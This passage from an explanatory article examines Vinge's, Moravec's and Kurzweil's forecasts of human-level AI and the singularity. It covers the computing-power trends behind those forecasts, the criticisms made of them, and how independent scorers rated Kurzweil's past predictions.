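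The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on the hardware trend, for which he cited *Mind Children*. His forecast is therefore not independent of Moravec's. He did not show how he calculated 2005 or 2030 from that trend. The closest he came in the essay was to report that most participants in a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. That would be between 2002 and 2032, almost the same as Vinge's range.

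Vinge's upper limit of 2030 for superhuman machines was bold. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, they could easily come later than that, because he expected software to take longer than hardware. He thought that writing the software would involve many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

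Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without any generally accepted superhuman intelligence, but his range stays open until the end of 2030. People may still disagree then about whether he was right. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test, so a generous judge might say that his third route had succeeded in 1993.

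If the singularity was not going to happen, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly in about 2005, but mainly because of heat. Manufacturers kept increasing total performance by putting more processors on each chip.

### The machines that arrived

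The hardware forecasts have held up well. In 1988 Moravec forecast that a supercomputer capable of 10 trillion operations per second would be available for $10 million before 2010. He later reported that by 2004 Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 1998 he expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match the brain within a decade. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion operations per second in 2005.

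Cheap machines took longer. These approximate figures count arithmetic operations per second, using measured speeds for the supercomputers and theoretical maximums for the graphics cards:

| Year | Fastest supercomputer | A leading consumer graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.6 quadrillion | 1.3 trillion for $499 |
| 2020 | Over 400 quadrillion | 30 trillion for $699 |
| 2025 | Over 1.7 quintillion | 105 trillion for $1,999 |

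On this measure, a computer matching Moravec's figure for the brain cost a few thousand dollars by 2026, so his forecast of a $1,000 machine before 2030 looks close to right. One could object that he measured ordinary processors running varied programs, and a good desktop processor of 2020 ran at roughly a million MIPS, a hundredth of the target. Graphics chips get their speed by doing many similar calculations at once, but neural networks need that kind of computing.

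Moravec was less accurate about how the improvement would come. He expected that by about 2008 chips would include a growing number of components that exploit quantum interference, but manufacturers continued with conventional transistors. In the peer commentary, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen came closer, arguing that adding specialised but reprogrammable chips to an ordinary computer might provide enough power for human-level AI much sooner.

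### How uncertain is the figure for the brain?

Moravec called his figure "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000). It rests on the retina, a tiny and unusual piece of tissue. The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out in a reply to the 1998 paper that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His own estimate, based on the connections between groups of cells in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

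Moravec admitted that the retina was untypical and that he couldn't tell which way the error went. Evolution might have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin, which would make his figure too high. But the need for transparency might also have restricted the retina's design, which would make it too low. He also understated the retina's size, describing it as less than a centimetre square when an adult human retina covers about ten square centimetres. Correcting this would cut his estimate for the brain by more than a factor of ten.

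Another reader, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside each neuron also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared programs with the output of the whole retina, so his figure already included whatever happened inside its cells. This is a good answer for the retina, but his estimate still assumes that other brain tissue computes about as intensively.

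Errors in estimating the brain's computing power change the forecast date relatively little, because computer power grows exponentially. If the brain needs a hundred times more computing than Moravec thought, the date is about ten years later, the time needed for seven doublings at 18 months each. Only a very large error would ruin the forecast. A minority at the 1992 workshop thought the computers of the time might be ten orders of magnitude too weak, a gap that would take 33 doublings, or about 50 years, to close.

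### Does the software follow?

Moravec claimed that powerful enough hardware would exist by a certain date and, separately, that human-level software would soon follow. In *Mind Children* he expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by about 2028. He also predicted there that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", as Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the hardware became cheap.

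Critics have sometimes treated Moravec's forecast of computing power as a forecast of human-level AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with an imaginary Moravec who predicts human-level AI in about 2010. The researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that this was probably a misreading. Moravec had named 2010 as the date by which a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for human-level AI, and Christiano thought Moravec's date for the effects of AI was vaguer, between 2010 and 2030.

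Moravec's forecasts about simpler robots offer an early test of the second claim. In *The Universal Robot* he estimated that a general-purpose robot would need a billion operations per second. He expected such robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought they would clean bathrooms, cook meals and tune cars. By 2004 Seegrid, a company he had co-founded, was building self-navigating vehicles with about that much computing power on board. But robots that could do all those household jobs had not arrived by 2010, and they are still not common in 2026, more than twenty years after the hardware became available.

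Moravec's main evidence that hardware determined how fast AI progressed was the history of the field. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had to use cheaper and cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. When their computers finally improved in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

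In his reply to the 1998 paper, the economist Robin Hanson found this suggestive but incomplete. He pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they obviously needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, so faster machines might do little for them. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, added that speed was only one necessary condition. Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that would make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, and he thought little had come of it.

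Moravec's first main answer was that AI researchers had been using computers a hundred million times too weak. He compared AI with a mouse, which nobody expects to reach human intelligence because its brain is only about a thousandth the size of a person's. His second was that evolution had produced human intelligence through small, useful steps, in no more than 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", and that engineers could follow a similar path and occasionally look at biology's solutions.

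The mouse example shows that human-level intelligence requires a minimum amount of computing power, but not that this amount is sufficient. The argument from evolution shows that such intelligence can be developed, but not how quickly engineers could do it. To fill this gap, Hanson asked for a model of how many trials were needed and how researchers and computers together would produce them. Moravec had sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20, when their computers become powerful enough, but he had simply assumed that they would have made the necessary discoveries by then.

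The computing power needed for human-level intelligence also depends on the software. In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, Moravec explained that engineers could copy the brain neuron by neuron, which would need enormous computing power but little understanding of intelligence. They could instead imitate what larger parts of the brain do, which would need less computing power but much better programs.

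The language models of the 2020s needed vastly more computing power than early AI researchers had, as Moravec argued. They also needed better methods for training neural networks and an enormous supply of written text, which fits Hanson's point about knowledge. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power about twenty years before prominent people began claiming that AGI had arrived, so even if those claims are right, the software did not quickly follow the hardware.

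Moravec cared about the date when cheap machines would arrive, and the delay measured from then would be close to zero. But his reason for waiting until the hardware cost $1,000 was wrong. Companies built the leading systems in data centres costing billions of dollars, long before they could have done so on a home computer. In 1998 a reader, David Villa, had suggested that a $20 million machine would be worth buying for AI, partly because intelligent machines could help to build better ones. Moravec replied that too few people believed it would pay off. Yet he had already described why it might: a factory could train a program once on a huge computer and then copy the result into any number of robots.

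### How readers received the forecasts

Computer scientists disagreed more about what the hardware trend meant than about the trend itself. John McCarthy, Moravec's former adviser at Stanford, thought existing computers were already fast enough for AI. He recommended *Mind Children* to its publisher, but in his reader's report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He also wanted Moravec to be more open about his wishful thinking, especially in the passages about extremely small computers. Kirkus Reviews was more enthusiastic and called the book a "dizzying display of intellect and wild imaginings".

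According to Moravec, many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and thought centuries more likely. Hanson wrote that the 1998 paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but criticised Moravec for not answering obvious objections. Moravec cheerfully agreed that the paper was a popular chapter and said he was better at making up ideas than fighting for them.

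Some readers also wanted to act on the forecasts. The Extropians, a transhumanist group, drew on both Moravec and Vinge. Moravec put Vinge's essay on the website for his own 1998 book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar comparisons between brains and computers in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

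Researchers were still using brain comparisons more than twenty years later. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a 169-page report for Open Philanthropy that gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky wrote his 2021 essay in response. He rejected Cotra's method but expected human-level AI sooner than she did.

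## Kurzweil: human-level machines by 2029, the singularity by 2045

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same computing trend as Moravec and Vinge to forecast human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, the best-known dates for these events. He had already built a reading machine for the blind and a synthesiser that imitated a grand piano, and he later joined Google. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of technological change because new products often fail by reaching the market at the wrong time.

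### What stayed fixed and what moved

Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date since 1999 and his 2045 date since 2005, but he has changed what he expects to happen in those years.

| Book | Machines pass the Turing test | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) | Between 2020 and 2070 | No date |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | By 2029 | No date |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | By 2029 | 2045: the machine intelligence created that year is a billion times all human intelligence |
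| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | By 2029 | 2045: people have expanded their own minds "millions-fold" |

Kurzweil treats passing the Turing test as proof of human-level intelligence, because he thinks a machine would need full command of language and common sense to pass. His version is harder than the five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, and under its rules each judge questions each contestant for two hours. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024), he says that a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, since solving any maths problem instantly would give it away.

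He has also predicted AGI, a more demanding target, for the same year. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that, when discussing the 2024 book with the Guardian, he gave 2029 for both human-level intelligence and AGI. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) reports that by AGI he means a computer that does every job better and faster than people. But he told the Guardian that AI might trail the best people at a few skills for some years after 2029. With that allowance, a skill that machines still lacked at the end of 2029 would not by itself prove the forecast wrong.

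Kurzweil still held to both dates in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). Some recent coverage, such as Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, repeats the 2024 book and the Guardian interview, so it isn't evidence that he has reconsidered the dates in light of newer AI systems.

Kurzweil's explanation for the 2029 date has also changed. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said that researchers would have finished reverse engineering the human brain by then. In a later talk, reproduced in the collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he had based the date on the growth of computing power per dollar.

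### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He set it out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay that applies it to biological evolution as well as technology. For technology, the argument has four steps:

1. People use the tools from one stage of progress to build the next, so progress speeds up.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it. The rate of growth therefore rises too.
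3. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth only until it reaches its limits.
4. A new method then takes over, and exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but Kurzweil's line curved upwards because the growth rate was increasing.

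Kurzweil also claims that the rate of progress in technology as a whole doubles every decade. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the prediction he draws from this, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. The arithmetic works if each decade is counted at its final rate, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is about 20,000. But nobody has a unit for a "year of progress", so the claim is almost impossible to test, and much harder to check than the price of computing.

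Critics usually object that every growth curve eventually flattens. Kurzweil agrees that this happens to each method of computing. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor parts would be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that integrated circuits were already the fifth method, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and that a sixth would replace them. By 2005 he favoured carbon nanotube circuits.

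Readers argued about this reply when the Australian economist John Quiggin posted *Singularity draft review* (2005), his assessment of Kurzweil's book. One asked why, if growth has a limit, anyone should expect another thirty years of it. Tyler Emerson, who defended Kurzweil, answered that the limit was extremely distant, because the physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle do about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. This shows that enormous growth is physically possible, but not that engineers will achieve it on schedule. Kurzweil based the schedule on four past changes of method, which is a small sample.

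Computing kept getting cheaper, but nanotubes did not replace silicon. Quiggin wrote in 2005 that the chip industry's plans allowed for perhaps a 100-fold increase in power. By Kurzweil's count in his 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005.

Growth was also slower than Kurzweil had predicted. In *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), he said the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. Over 18 years, that would have produced about a 262,000-fold increase, 23 times the increase he later counted. The 2024 book gives a doubling time of about 16 months and describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, instead of the upward curve he described in 2001. He still says the world is on schedule for the singularity.

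### The calculation behind 2045

The missing upward curve matters because the date of 2045 depends on it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the 2005 book. With Kurzweil's estimate for a single brain added, it runs as follows:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Rounding the world's population up to ten billion gives 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁶ for all human brains together.
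2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. By then the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, up from just over $100 billion in 2005. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new computers will do at least 10¹⁷ × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then do 10²⁶ × 10⁹ = 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains.
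5. Kurzweil judges that the change in the early 2030s will not be profound enough to count as the singularity, but that the change in the mid-2040s will be. He therefore sets the date at 2045.

Kurzweil's own 2005 summary gives the same brain estimate, date and factor of a billion, but is more optimistic about 2030. It predicts that $1,000 will then buy a thousand times the power of a human brain, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a hundred times the figure in step 2. The book's range for total new computing power in the early 2030s, 10²⁶ to 10²⁹, is wide enough to cover the difference.

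Even from the more optimistic starting point, yearly doubling would not bring the power of all human brains within reach of $1,000 until 2053, because going from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁶ takes about 23 doublings. To get there by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every eight months from 2030. An earlier version of the forecast was closer to steady growth. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004) quotes figures from the 2001 essay in which $1,000 buys the power of one brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049.

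Kurzweil's starting point was also too optimistic. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in late 2011. But he also expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. Even in 2025, the leading consumer graphics card offered only about 53 trillion calculations per second for $1,000, roughly 1/200 of the target.

Repeating the calculation from the 2025 card gives a much later date, about 2080, because reaching 10²⁶ takes about 41 doublings at 16 months each. If a million times all human intelligence is enough, which is one way to read the 2024 book's "millions-fold", the date is about 2066. AI chips can work perhaps thirty times as fast with less precise numbers, but that would bring the dates forward by only six or seven years. Spending ten times as much on computers would bring them forward by another four or five.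 The singularity would be possible by 2045 if intelligent machines sped up chip design, as Kurzweil could argue, but nobody has yet observed that acceleration.

AI Impacts points out several other gaps in the reasoning, the most important being that nothing in the calculation explains the threshold of a billion. If the computers built each year in the early 2030s are as powerful as all human brains combined, one would expect a profound change then. A billion makes more sense as an upper limit, by which something disruptive should already have happened. Kurzweil also counts only the computers built in a given year when he should count all those in use, although the two totals would be similar if computers last only a few years.

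The calculation also leaves out software. Elsewhere in the book Kurzweil says that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and that researchers will learn to write the software by studying the brain. He expected effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s because the resolution of brain scanning was doubling each year. AI Impacts objects that he never uses this progress to estimate when the software would be ready.

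### Choosing the points on the curve

Some critics doubted that the acceleration was real. One of Kurzweil's charts runs from the origin of life to the personal computer and shows the gaps between major events getting shorter. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen events to fit the line. People remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, so almost any list of milestones will cluster near the present, whether or not change is speeding up.

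Kurzweil answered by plotting 15 lists from other sources, including an encyclopaedia and a natural history museum, and found the same pattern. This shows that the pattern didn't depend on his own choice of events, but it doesn't fully answer Myers, because the people who compiled the other lists would also have known more about recent history.

Kurzweil used a collection of milestones compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from it. Modis argued that natural growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Kurzweil often says that technology is reaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis replied that on an S-curve, something that has reached the knee will grow only about another hundredfold. Computing power per dollar has grown by much more than that since 2005. But Modis was mainly concerned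 with the complexity of technology and society as a whole, which has no agreed measure.

A curve can fit the past well and still fail within decades. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted an equation to population estimates covering nearly two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here *N* is the world's population and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87 (Friday 13 November 2026), the divisor approaches zero, so the population approaches infinity. The reasoning resembles Kurzweil's. More people develop better technology, which lets the population grow even faster.

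The equation gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, close to the actual 3 billion. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, but the actual population was 7.8 billion. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by a larger percentage each year. Instead, growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed because people chose to have fewer children. Kurzweil's forecast is less extreme, since he says that growth will stay finite and uses "singularity" only as a metaphor. But it also depends on a growth rate that keeps rising.

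### Does the brain get harder to understand?

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had funded a large brain research institute, so he knew the field Kurzweil was relying on for software. In a 2011 article in *Technology Review*, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not bring about the singularity without a deep understanding of how the mind works. They expected progress towards that understanding to slow, because each discovery about the brain reveals more detail and requires more specialised theories. They called this the "complexity brake", and thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

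The neuroscientist David Linden made a similar objection. He thought that data about the brain might be growing exponentially but that insight into it was growing only steadily.

Kurzweil replied to Allen in the same magazine that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome contains it. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, less than many computer programs. Because the brain has trillions of connections, he argued, most of its structure must come from repeating a limited number of patterns, and researchers need to understand only those patterns.

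The reply is good evidence against the idea that every circuit in the brain has its own design. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome works inside a living cell, which supplies much that the instructions leave out. A brain also learns a great deal after birth that isn't in the genome.

Neither man's account matches what happened next. Allen was closer to the truth about neuroscience, since by late 2024 the largest brain that researchers had completely mapped was a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. But engineers built language models that could write essays and pass professional exams without first working out how the brain does these things. The program that trains such a model is short, and the model learns the rest from text. This fits Kurzweil's view that a simple design can be enough, but undermines his claim that the design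 would come from studying the brain. It also undermines Allen's assumption that understanding had to come first, since researchers still don't fully understand how language models work.

### What cheaper computing does to the economy

Quiggin tested Kurzweil's argument by asking what people would do with almost free computing. He thought that progress outside computing and communications had become very slow. Americans, for instance, spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier. In 2005 he saw two possible outcomes of another thousandfold improvement in computing.

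Computers might keep doing much the same things, only faster and at almost no cost. They would then contribute less and less to economic growth, while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Or digital technology might take over more and more activities, as it had already done with photography and music, and those activities would then improve as fast as computing does. Growth in communications had risen from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% once people could send information digitally. If that happened across much of the economy, even for a few years, the result would be extraordinary.

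Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, or how strongly people respond to its price. If the price halves and people buy more than twice as much, the elasticity is above one and computing takes up a growing share of the economy, but if they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks. Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one. He was unconvinced by the singularity and called it science fiction, but thought even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

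This is one of the more useful criticisms because it gives readers something to measure. It also separates the growth of computing, which Quiggin accepted, from that growth's effect on everything else. He saw little need to change the review when he reposted it in *Singularity review repost* (2012).

Quiggin republished it in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), after noticing that economists were having the same debate about AI. The subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which has a reputation for always being 20 years away. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil because he has never moved his date for the singularity, which was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away now.

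### From ridicule to partial agreement

Kurzweil's forecasts have divided other technologists. Kushner reports in *When Humans & Machines Merge* that Bill Gates called Kurzweil the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI, while the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier called the singularity "a new religion".

Kurzweil often says that his 1999 forecast alarmed people so much that Stanford held a conference about it. Speaking from memory, he told RIA Novosti that about 1,000 people attended and that they expected human-level machines to take 100 years. The event was a public discussion in April 2000 titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", so the 100-year figure may come partly from the title.

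Its organiser was Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who found it hard to either dismiss or accept Kurzweil's ideas. In a 2007 interview he compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, because nobody could separate the good ideas from the bad. Hofstadter had also wondered whether the human brain might be too weak to understand itself. Kurzweil responded in his 2005 book that researchers had already modelled several brain regions successfully.

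IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, devoted its June 2008 issue to the singularity. The science writer John Horgan argued that copying a mind would require knowing how the brain's electrical signals represent thoughts, and that neuroscientists had not worked this out. Another contributor wrote that his grandmother had seen the arrival of cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and television, and that the inventions of his own lifetime had changed life far less. Gordon Moore, whose law was the best-known example of the trend Kurzweil relied on, gave "never" as his date for the singularity.

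The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers in 2008 to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, wanted the field to respond to growing public worry about machines escaping human control. After meeting in California in February 2009, the panel reported that its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity. It still recommended more research into ways of checking how complex AI systems would behave. The panel gave no probabilities, so we cannot compare the accuracy of its views with that of Kurzweil's dates.

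Opinion moved towards Kurzweil's forecast after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he had once expected machines more intelligent than people to take 30 to 50 years, but now thought five to 20 more likely. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, shortened his estimate similarly. Hofstadter, who had expected human-level machines to be centuries away, said part of him now thought five years and part of him 20. None of them firmly predicted 2029, but it falls within all their ranges. Demis Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029 is closer to Kurzweil's than theirs are.

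Kurzweil also claims support from Metaculus. In the 2024 book he says that its users' forecast for AI had been in the 2040s or 2050s, reached 2029 in May 2022, and later fell to 2026 at one point. Those dates appear to come from a question about "weakly general" AI, which a system could satisfy with a short list of achievements, including doing well on exams and at an old video game. Users gave later dates for a stricter question that also covered robotics.

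Hinton and Hofstadter changed their minds because of what language models could do. They had known about the falling price of computing for decades without accepting Kurzweil's conclusion, so their agreement supports his date more than it supports his method.

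## How Kurzweil's predictions have been scored

Kurzweil also cites his record as a reason to trust his dates. He says that 86% of his predictions for 2009 came true, and admirers often repeat the figure. Other people who have checked his predictions put the share between 7% and 50%. Most of these scores concern his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

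### The scores

Kurzweil scored his predictions for 2009 twice in 2010. The blogger Michael Anissimov had listed seven that seemed to have failed, and Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. According to IEEE Spectrum, he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the predictions one by one and counted 147. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up the 86%.

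Kurzweil's complaint about Anissimov was fair, because a list of failures can't show how common failures are. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2014 review of famous AI predictions, avoided this problem by picking ten of the chapter's 63 paragraphs at random. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify one. If 86% of the chapter had been right, nine random picks would include four or more failures only about one time in 40.

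Armstrong asked for volunteers because he did not want to rely on his own judgement. Nine people rated 172 statements on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", and a second group from a volunteering website made a separate assessment (Armstrong, *Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. Two years later a software engineer checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% figure.

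| Assessor | Source text | Items | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count, 2010 | 1999 book, for 2009 | 108 | Five categories of his own | 102 correct or essentially correct (94%) |
| Kurzweil, second count, 2010 | The same | 147 | Correct, essentially correct, partially correct, wrong | 127 correct or essentially correct (86%) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | The same | 172 | Five points, true to false | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
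| Second group of volunteers, 2013 | The same | 172 | The same | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 1999 book, for 2019 | 105 | The same | 24% true or weakly true, about 65% false or weakly false |
| A software engineer, 2022 | Wikipedia's list, from several books, for dates up to 2019 | 59 | Right or wrong as written | 4 right (7%) |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the votes they cast, not of the predictions. In 2020, 12% of the votes were "true", but this doesn't mean that the volunteers found 12% of the predictions true. Averaging the votes on each prediction puts only three of the 105 closest to "true" and 32 at the "false" end. Averaging is a strict test, because a few dissenting votes can pull a prediction out of the top category.

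### Why the scores differ

Counts of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 vary. Armstrong started from 63 paragraphs, Kurzweil counted 108 and then 147, and the volunteers had a list of 172. How a scorer divides the text affects the result, because a bold claim and an easy one count equally once they are separate items. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that most local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks even though the only interesting part of the forecast had failed.

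Some predictions also rest on the same assumption, so they tend to be right or wrong together. In 2020 the volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 predictions, and they called all five false. All five depended on convincing virtual reality or projection. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and another was that a machine could convincingly reproduce touch over the whole body. The scoring therefore counted one large mistake about virtual reality at least five times. Overlap can also work in Kurzweil's favour, since someone who is right about the price of chips can make a dozen correct predictions about different kinds of computer.

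Credit for partial truth makes a large difference too. When Armstrong published his verdicts on the ten random paragraphs, one reader gave Kurzweil four out of ten, and another gave him one or two because he required every part of a paragraph to be right. The prediction about cables shows how this works. Kurzweil wrote that "cables are disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-distance wireless. Three scorers applied three different rules:

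| Rule | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trend must be in the right direction | Wireless devices were spreading, and Kurzweil had not claimed that cables would be gone | Correct (Kurzweil) |
| Partial truth earns partial credit | Wireless devices were spreading, but offices were still full of cables | Weakly true (Armstrong) |
| The whole statement must be true as written | Cables had not come close to disappearing, even by 2022 | Wrong (the software engineer) |

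Another reader, who judged the five devices separately, thought Kurzweil was right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. If the general trend counts as a sixth item, Kurzweil got two out of six right.

Kurzweil's own rule is too generous here, because almost any prediction that a technology will spread counts as true if its use grows even slightly. But the strictest rule can also give silly results. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, would both be in wide use by 2019. The software engineer marked this wrong because the prediction required both. Yet most speech recognition and machine translation used neural networks by then, an idea that most people would have dismissed in 1999, as a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out.

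Vague wording also made it easier for Kurzweil to mark his predictions correct. He had written that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing, among other things, music players that people clipped to their sleeves and a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get "close to a dozen", he counted the printer on the desk and suggested that a chip with several processing cores contained several computers, which is not how an ordinary reader in 1999 would have understood the prediction.

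Kurzweil also claimed that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, were already in common use. IEEE Spectrum called them a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015. This disagreement is about the facts as well as the wording. The volunteers could also have made factual mistakes, since some may not have known about the newest products. Armstrong could have tested this by showing them Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to vote again.

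Leniency about dates explains only part of the gap. Without the 12 predictions that Kurzweil marked "essentially correct", his score is still 78%, nearly twice what the first group of volunteers gave him. One of these near misses was a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second, which he had expected by 2009 and IBM planned to have running in 2012. His leniency went somewhat further, because he also cited products from 2010, such as the iPad, to support predictions he marked simply "correct". Armstrong was also flexible, accepting anything in his random sample that had happened by the end of 2011.

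An author is likely to interpret his own predictions generously. Another professional futurist who scored his own forecasts from the 1990s rated 66% of them correct and 22% essentially correct, a total of 88%.

### Which predictions did better

Kurzweil's predictions were least accurate on virtual reality, the physical form of computers and medicine. He expected carbon nanotubes to be the main material of computer circuits by 2019, but manufacturers were still using silicon. He predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by the same year, but in the United States it was about 79. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year.

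Kurzweil's 1999 book makes a prediction about cancer and then disowns it, so a scorer could count the passage as a success or a failure, or leave it out. IEEE Spectrum describes the passage, which concerns drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. In his own voice, Kurzweil suggests only that the drugs will help to reduce cancer. An imaginary interviewer from the future then tells him that the drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he wasn't willing to predict that.

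Kurzweil's predictions about software were better. By 2019 people could dictate to their phones and use translation apps in conversation, and both had become good enough for everyday use only in the previous few years. The volunteers gave their second-best average score to his prediction about privacy, that people would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. They gave the best score to a much safer prediction, that there would still be a human underclass.

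This pattern is mildly encouraging for his forecast of human-level machines, which is mostly about software. But the pattern rests on few successes, and nobody chose the categories before looking at the results.

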